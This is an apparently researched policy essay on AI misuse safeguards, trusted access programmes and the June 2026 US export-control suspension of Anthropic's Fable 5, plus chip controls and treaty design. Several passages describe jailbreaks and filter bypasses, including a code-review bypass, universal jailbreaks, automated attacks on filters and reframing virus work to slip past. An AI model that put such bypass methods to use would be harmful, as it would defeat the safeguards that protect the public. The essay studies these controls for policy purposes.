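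To guard against the worse kinds, Anthropic sets its filters to block a range of requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only requests in that margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses it was not supposed to identify. Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags ordinary programming more often. The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it does not predict how well the filter would block a new one.

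Anthropic also said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This was weak evidence at the time, because the public had had access to the model for only three days before its suspension. By September the company had commissioned outside tests of Fable 5.1's cyber filters and still reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

The record for biology is longer and less reassuring. In a test published in early 2025, Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. That May, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that a participant in a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak. Anthropic fixed the flaw and paid the finder $25,000.

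In December 2025, Britain's AISI reported that its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. That is roughly a fortyfold increase, but AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to find would stop most novices but would be little obstacle to a well-funded group.

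In February 2026, AISI researchers also described an automated attack that defeated filters made by Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack set off many alarms, so a company that monitored accounts as well as single conversations would have a good chance of noticing it. This is the best argument for using the controls together.

Monitoring helps more when banned users can't easily open new accounts. Suppose an attacker has to make 200 blocked requests before finding a jailbreak, and each one has a 2% chance of getting the account closed. A single account has only about a 2% chance of lasting that long (0.98²⁰⁰). But an attacker who can open a new account after each ban and carry on would lose only about four accounts (200 × 0.02). Strict identity checks would make those accounts much harder to replace.

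Most of the newest figures come from the companies. MCNAIR noted that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risk, though it gave outside groups a near-final version to review for several other risks. AISI and other outside groups tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

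### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report shows how hard it is to judge biologists by what they type. It describes five cases, all involving models less capable than Fable and Mythos.

One of them came from the platform for virologists. In May 2026, a request came through the platform for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was planned for a military research institute. The filter blocked every exchange about the application. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit the project's research write-ups, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains.

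Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. In this case, Anthropic's filters worked as intended. They block such work on its stronger models, so the whole exchange took place on two of its weakest, and the company estimates that the help was mainly clerical.

Opus 5, a much more capable model, drafted a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter did not block it because the project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene. Someone else could learn from the same finding which gene to keep or strengthen.

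The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and most of the work passed the filter. Anthropic had designed the filter to stop novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, but these researchers were trained scientists designing new compounds, mostly for what they said were medical purposes.

Anthropic wrote of the scientists in all five cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said nobody announces a plan to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

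Peaceful and hostile projects look alike because they often need the same work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom that makes human blood pressure crash. Scientists may not even know what their work is for. The Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

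Anthropic's suspicions therefore rested heavily on circumstantial evidence: a military institute, a disguised location, and an instruction to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports. Some of these clues are weak. A scientist in a country where Anthropic does not sell its models has to disguise their location to use Claude for anything. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The instruction to be vague is more worrying, although laboratories also hide unpublished work from competitors.

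Anthropic concludes that filters cannot allow the benefits while preventing the harm, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer help with advanced biology. The company sells such access, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The conclusion is still a reasonable reading of the cases, because better filters could not have determined what these scientists intended.

The cases are less informative about terrorists. All five involved working scientists, several of them with state support, who could have continued without Claude. A small group with less training would probably ask cruder questions, which the filters are better at catching. But it could also buy access from the same kind of reseller, which would make it harder for Anthropic to link the group's questions.

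### Why a small error rate flags so many people

Attackers are extremely rare, so almost everyone a filter flags is innocent. Suppose that a company has 100 million users, of whom ten are attackers. Its filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 100,000 people. The chance that a flagged user is an attacker is

9 ÷ (9 + 100,000) ≈ 0.009%,

or about 1 in 11,000. A filter with a tenth as many false alarms would still flag 10,000 innocent people, and the chance would rise only to about 1 in 1,100.

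These figures assume an error rate per user. If the filter instead wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and the mistakes are independent, someone who sends 1,000 requests a year has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In practice, the mistakes will fall mostly on people whose work is close to the dangerous subject. A virologist, for example, may set off a biology filter every day.

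How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what it does when a question is flagged. If it sends the question to a slightly weaker model, 100,000 false alarms are a nuisance, but closing the account each time would wrong 100,000 customers. No police force could investigate that many people if the company reported them.

A company could have staff review each case first. At 15 minutes each, 100,000 reviews would take 25,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for a dozen people. A large AI company can pay for that. But the reviewers would have the same text the filter had, and it would often be as ambiguous as in the five biology cases.

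Trusted access separates people who have a professional reason to ask from other users. Few of the 100 million users need advanced virology, so a company can block the subject for the general public and inconvenience mainly scientists. It can then check those scientists individually, using evidence that a filter doesn't have. Whether this is fair to them depends on how quickly and evenly the company checks them.

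### The cost to biologists and defenders

The safeguards have affected biologists most so far. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it admitted that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. An August update cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting Fable 5 answer everyday questions about health and schoolwork. With Fable 5.2 in November, biology blocks fell by about another 40%. If the two measurements are comparable, biology questions now trigger the filter about 9% as often as they did at launch (0.15 × 0.6).

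Blocks would also fall if the filter missed more dangerous requests, but Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The August changes targeted plainly harmless questions and did little for professionals. Fable 5.2 still sends most biology research to Opus 5, and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work.

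Researchers outside the access programme cannot use Mythos to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, which is often the first step in drug discovery. The loss could be considerable. Anthropic reports that nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs worked when outside laboratories tested them on 12 targets, while 10–15% is typical in the field.

But the gap between models may be small. In a later test of protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, scored 82.6%. If Opus is nearly as good, vetted access to an Opus model might serve many researchers almost as well. An attacker would also gain almost as much from Opus, so its safeguards matter nearly as much as those on Mythos.

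The benefits of access are easier to count for defenders of computer systems. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified weaknesses in their software between April and July 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, who classified their findings in different ways. A utility outside the programme could not use Mythos to look for similar weaknesses, and the delay would be harmful if attackers found them first.

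Access has widened since. The Defense tier is open to many ordinary security teams, and by the end of November verified teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). The rules still favour established institutions. An independent researcher can qualify for the Defense tier with a record of reporting security weaknesses, which a talented newcomer lacks. Independent researchers cannot join the Red Team tier. A foreign electricity company that wants the Specialized tier must pass a review involving the US government.

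Biology has a similar problem, because protocols like those of large drug companies are expensive. A university laboratory in a poorer country may be studying a local outbreak that other countries want to know about, but have neither a service agreement nor an inspector's certificate. Companies could reduce the unfairness by publishing their criteria, setting deadlines for decisions and letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company. They could also let a sponsor, such as a known institution, take responsibility for a smaller partner. All of this would take staff time, and attackers might try each new route into the programme.

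Anthropic's position as gatekeeper became more awkward in September, when *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the company had its own biology laboratory near San Francisco. Anthropic had earlier bought Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million in stock. It says it wants to work on diseases that the drug industry neglects, but it may still have to decide whether a competitor's scientists can use its best model.

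The companies also choose how strict to be. After the September report, US congressman Greg Casar objected that the country was relying on AI companies to voluntarily block work on weapons of mass destruction, according to Common Dreams. A company that turns away biologists loses some of them to competitors with looser filters, so even a cautious company has a commercial reason to loosen its own.

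## Government controls on models

A company must obey its government even if it loosens its own safeguards to keep customers. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models for the first time, and Anthropic's two newest models became unavailable to everyone. This is the best test so far of whether a state can control access to a model, although it concerned hacking rather than biological weapons.

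### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). Anthropic gave officials a preview of its next model and released it on 9 June, as Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners.

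Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House. Senior officials then spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company, which is an investor in Anthropic, was answering a government request for feedback.

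At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

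The government and the company describe that day differently. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the weakness (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later claimed the controls came two hours after Anthropic refused to withdraw the model. Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026) notes that this account lacks independent confirmation. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He told Congress in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

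Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that no company could release a frontier model if every such finding justified a recall. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a legal process with clear rules.

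There may have been another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company. If the report is right, the public argument about Amazon's discovery was partly irrelevant.

On 26 June Lutnick let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter against Amazon's technique. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research.

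### The same answers from other models

During the suspension, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The order therefore prevented nothing for these tasks, since an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 instead.

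Anthropic ran this comparison in its own defence, and the comparison covers only what Amazon asked. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept its users from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A small gap in them might have pointed to a larger one, and officials could not rule that out in a day. However, Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's specialists agreed more with the company than with Lutnick.

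Hoefer, a government relations strategist, thinks officials have not decided what would justify a restriction. They could restrict only models that give attackers something they can't already get elsewhere, or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's results would determine the decision under the first standard but would be irrelevant under the second. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the second standard because it is easier to apply than the first, which requires them to know what every other model can do.

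The first standard is still better for stopping terrorists, because the second would keep a restriction in force after it no longer protected anyone. The second has an advantage earlier, when officials suspect a model is uniquely dangerous but cannot yet prove it.

### What the order could and could not reach

Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was shut down, and after that nobody could use it. If it had been an open-weight model, thousands of people could have downloaded it in that time.

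The order was also imprecise. It was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans too. Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the restriction would have been a poor way to keep the model from terrorists. Export rules do not count American citizens and permanent residents as foreign, so an American extremist could have kept using Fable 5 while Anthropic's foreign engineers could not. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case, was American. Trusted access is at least based on a person's work and institution, which are better evidence of intent than nationality.

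The case provides very little evidence about biological weapons. Anthropic could compare models quickly because anyone can run the same request on each and see whether the code works. In biology, Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions to learn whether models helped novices. A commerce secretary who received a worrying report about a pathogen would have to decide on much weaker evidence.

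Defenders would also need more time. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that a few weeks might be enough for software companies to fix the weaknesses Mythos found, but that vaccines, stockpiles and better buildings take far longer. Eighteen days, which would help a browser maker, would be almost useless to a health ministry. The order is also not evidence that controls stop attacks, because nobody has identified an attacker it stopped.

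### Whether answering a question is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers. The department had not previously applied one to every foreigner in the world.

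The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, a purpose that does not readily explain cutting off a civilian, such as a lawyer, in Canada.

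It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology itself is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a hosted model does not transfer the technology itself, because the user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

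The government could answer that a rival can use a model's answers to distill it, so access gradually gives the technology away. The essay responds with the older example of compiled software. Showing it to a foreigner in America does not count as an export under the export rules, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

No court ruled on the controls before the government lifted them. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate rather than sue. The government was therefore very powerful in practice, but a company willing to go to court might have won, and a restriction that has to last for years needs a firmer legal basis.

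Export controls are better suited to secret model weights than to open ones, because sending a file of secret weights abroad resembles an ordinary export. The rules generally exempt software that its owner has made freely available, so the government's existing powers are weakest over open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

### Requests, threats and unfinished laws

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the rule on Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners while CAISI tested it. There were about 20 partners (Quartz, 2026), and OpenAI had shared their names with officials. The model's biological, coding and cyber abilities were among the reasons for the scrutiny. OpenAI agreed to the limited release but said it should not become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026).

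The limits ended in early July. A White House official then told Axios that the government had not given OpenAI permission because OpenAI had never needed any (*Scoop*, 2026). This is hard to take at face value because Kessler testified to Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael made a similar threat in October.

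In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a public rule requiring companies to get a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ training operations. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took somewhat less than that, so the rule might not have covered a model many people considered the best of its year. The rule exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

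As of early December 2026, no federal law let officials license a model or block its release. House members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July. In September, a bipartisan group of senators discussed letting the government block unsafe models and letting companies challenge those decisions in court. The senators had not moved forward by late October, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Trump's new AI task force has no statutory authority.

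The White House has a voluntary accord with six American companies on internal controls and audits. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. No Chinese developer of open-weight models has signed.

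Amodei published a stricter plan on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test the most advanced models, and wants evaluators to have the same access as a company's own staff. Officials could stop a company from training or using a model whose safeguards were too weak for its abilities. Unlike the June order, this plan would cover models that a company uses only internally. It would do little about an equally capable model published in another country, so it needs an international agreement.

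### Uranium and encryption

Optimists about such an agreement usually cite nuclear weapons, while sceptics often cite encryption. Nuclear control depends on enriched uranium and plutonium being hard to make. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can weigh a country's stocks, seal its containers and film its plants. The system has had serious failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. But nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them in the 1970s.

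In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, although there was no physical material to weigh. Companies could easily export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about a trillion, and by 1997 a graduate student in California could search through them in three and a half hours with about 250 ordinary computers. Cheap computing had made the exportable versions nearly useless, and any home computer could run the restricted ones.

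Publication also made the export restrictions on encryption hard to enforce. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread online in 1991, and in 1995 his supporters printed its source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad for others to scan. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their Knight Institute essay that protesters wore encryption code on T-shirts. The government had dropped most of its restrictions by 2000.

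AI resembles both cases, depending on whether someone is training a model or already has a finished one.

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Training a frontier model | A published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | A few chips to run it |
| Visible from outside | Large plants | Nothing | Large data centres | Nothing |
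| Cost of another copy | High, because each bomb needs new material | Almost none | High, because each new training run needs the chips again | Almost none |
| Effect of time | Production stays difficult | Computing gets cheaper | The same ability takes fewer chips | The same model runs on cheaper machines |
| Ordinary users | Mostly power companies | Almost everyone | A few companies | Almost everyone |

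Control could therefore work fairly well until someone publishes a dangerous model, and then fail suddenly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could survive a few countries leaving or refusing to join, but a single such country could cause a regime for AI models to fail.

AI is easier to control than encryption in one way. A competent programmer could write encryption software at home from a description of the method, but someone who reads how a company trained its model still has to do the training to get the weights.

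### Large training runs and small clusters

Any control that relies on models being hard to train must keep track of chips, and the newest American rule does this for one group of customers. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents large amounts of computing to companies from China or certain other countries. The threshold is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers must find out who ultimately owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

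To see what 750 chips can do, suppose that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. Then

time = operations ÷ (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second).

| Job | Operations | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A training run at the threshold of the 2025 rule | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
| Training GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 12 days |
| Training AlphaFold, the protein model | 10²⁰ | 6 minutes |

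Small jobs can't be split as efficiently among hundreds of chips, but the differences are too large for this to matter. Finishing the largest run in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. Including cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Kimi K3's weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 chips could hold them. Those chips would draw about 25 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars. A customer just below the new rule's threshold could run about 40 copies. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open-weight model, to fit on a single chip. A government would have to track individual chips, including resold ones, to stop a terrorist group from running an old model.

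The threshold also becomes less effective as training requires less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability falls 6-fold a year, a run that takes 29,000 chips today will take about 4,800 next year and 800 the year after. By then, a developer could train a model with the same ability on a cluster close to the size the rule exempts. Chip tracking can delay the first few developers to reach a dangerous ability, but it cannot stop all later developers.

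Even large purchases have escaped attention. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance saying that sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad needed a licence. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) says that American firms may have been making such sales for more than a year. The buyers could keep using the chips they already had. BIS has asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. That might pay for more checks on data centres, but it is unlikely to cover inspecting every rack of 18 chips.

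### What a treaty would need

An international regime would need a register of large chip clusters, inspectors to check it, a rule on publishing weights, and agreement between the United States and China. The register is the easiest part. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could track each large shipment from the factory to the data centre. They could also check operators' declarations against their electricity use.

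Inspecting the training itself is harder. An inspector can count chips, but a cluster training a weather model looks much like one training a virology model. To tell them apart, the inspector would need to see the company's records, which contain its most valuable secrets. The United States rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 partly to protect such secrets. Less intrusively, the inspector could test each finished model with an agreed set of questions on the developer's own computers, without receiving the weights. This would work only if the developer presented every model it had trained, so the inspector would still have to check that the declared training runs accounted for the computing used.

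A rule on open weights would have to say which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish and who decides. Before testing a model, testers would have to remove its refusals and try some extra training, since attackers would do the same. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that few capable models may pass a test that gives no credit for safeguards. They want CAISI to develop tests for open-weight models now, because a government that discovers a danger before there is an agreed test may simply ban such models.

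Violations of such a rule would be easy to detect because publishing a model is public. But punishment would not undo the release, so governments would have to approve the most capable models beforehand. They could exempt any model that adds nothing to what people can already download, which would spare most developers, including nearly all universities.

China's agreement matters more for preventing terrorism than for the other purposes of restricting models. The United States can slow a rival by denying it chips without its consent. But Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models, and only Beijing can make them stop. Amodei wants the United States to block chip shipments to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, which could give American companies time to be more careful. These measures would also give Beijing less reason to restrain its own companies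 at Washington's request.

Although the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more nuclear powers. Choussat expects rivals to have a similar shared interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists. But the two superpowers already had nuclear weapons and were asking other countries to go without them, whereas under an AI agreement American and Chinese companies would have to give something up themselves.

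American policy is also moving toward open-weight models. SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"* reports that Michael is uneasy about the growing use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. He considered auditing their weights, but he would rather see American open-weight models grow to compete with them. A treaty would instead require the United States and China to hold back their strongest open-weight models.

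### Who checks the controllers

Effective access restrictions would give a few governments and companies control over a technology that everyone else wants to use. The June order showed other countries what this could be like. British users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, even though Britain's AISI had helped test its safeguards before launch. Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations, and it was unclear whether European ones would get it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. HSF Kramer now advises companies to plan for suddenly losing American models they depend on.

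Governments could also misuse this power at home. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that courts have since blocked one such designation and upheld another. Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the June order. But when officials can withdraw a product by private letter, without giving reasons, a company can't tell whether they are worried about safety or retaliating. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that good relations with the government may matter as much as good safeguards. Large companies can maintain such relations more easily than small ones.

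Supporters of control can reply that a government can restrict a model and still share it with allies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off. A hosted model is easier to share than uranium because the host can monitor how people use it and revoke individual users' access. Allied hospitals and laboratories could get trusted access on the same terms as American ones, and allied governments could help decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

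The host can still switch the model off, which weakens this reply. An ally could insist on a promise of notice before any suspension, but a host government that feared an attack might break it. Keeping a copy of the weights in an allied country would be a stronger guarantee, but it would give thieves another target. Two or three well-guarded copies among close allies might be worth that risk. Countries outside the alliance would still depend on the goodwill of those inside it, so open-weight models would remain attractive to them.

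Checks on the government are easier to design. Representative Gregory Meeks complained in July that the government increasingly sets major policies through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to all. A law could require published standards, and independent testers could check the government's claims about a model as well as the company's. The Senate proposal would let a company challenge a ban in federal court. Anthropic would instead require the government to ask a court to block a model. Anthropic also opposes mandatory kill switches for entire models and would rather cut off a single dangerous customer.

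Courts are slow, and an attacker may need only a few answers. A law could therefore let officials suspend a hosted model immediately, but the suspension would expire after, say, two weeks unless a judge reviewed the evidence and extended the suspension. Under that rule, the government would have had to justify the June order to a judge before the end of the month. For open-weight models, the judge would have to decide before publication, when there is no record of misuse and the only evidence is what testers think the model could do.
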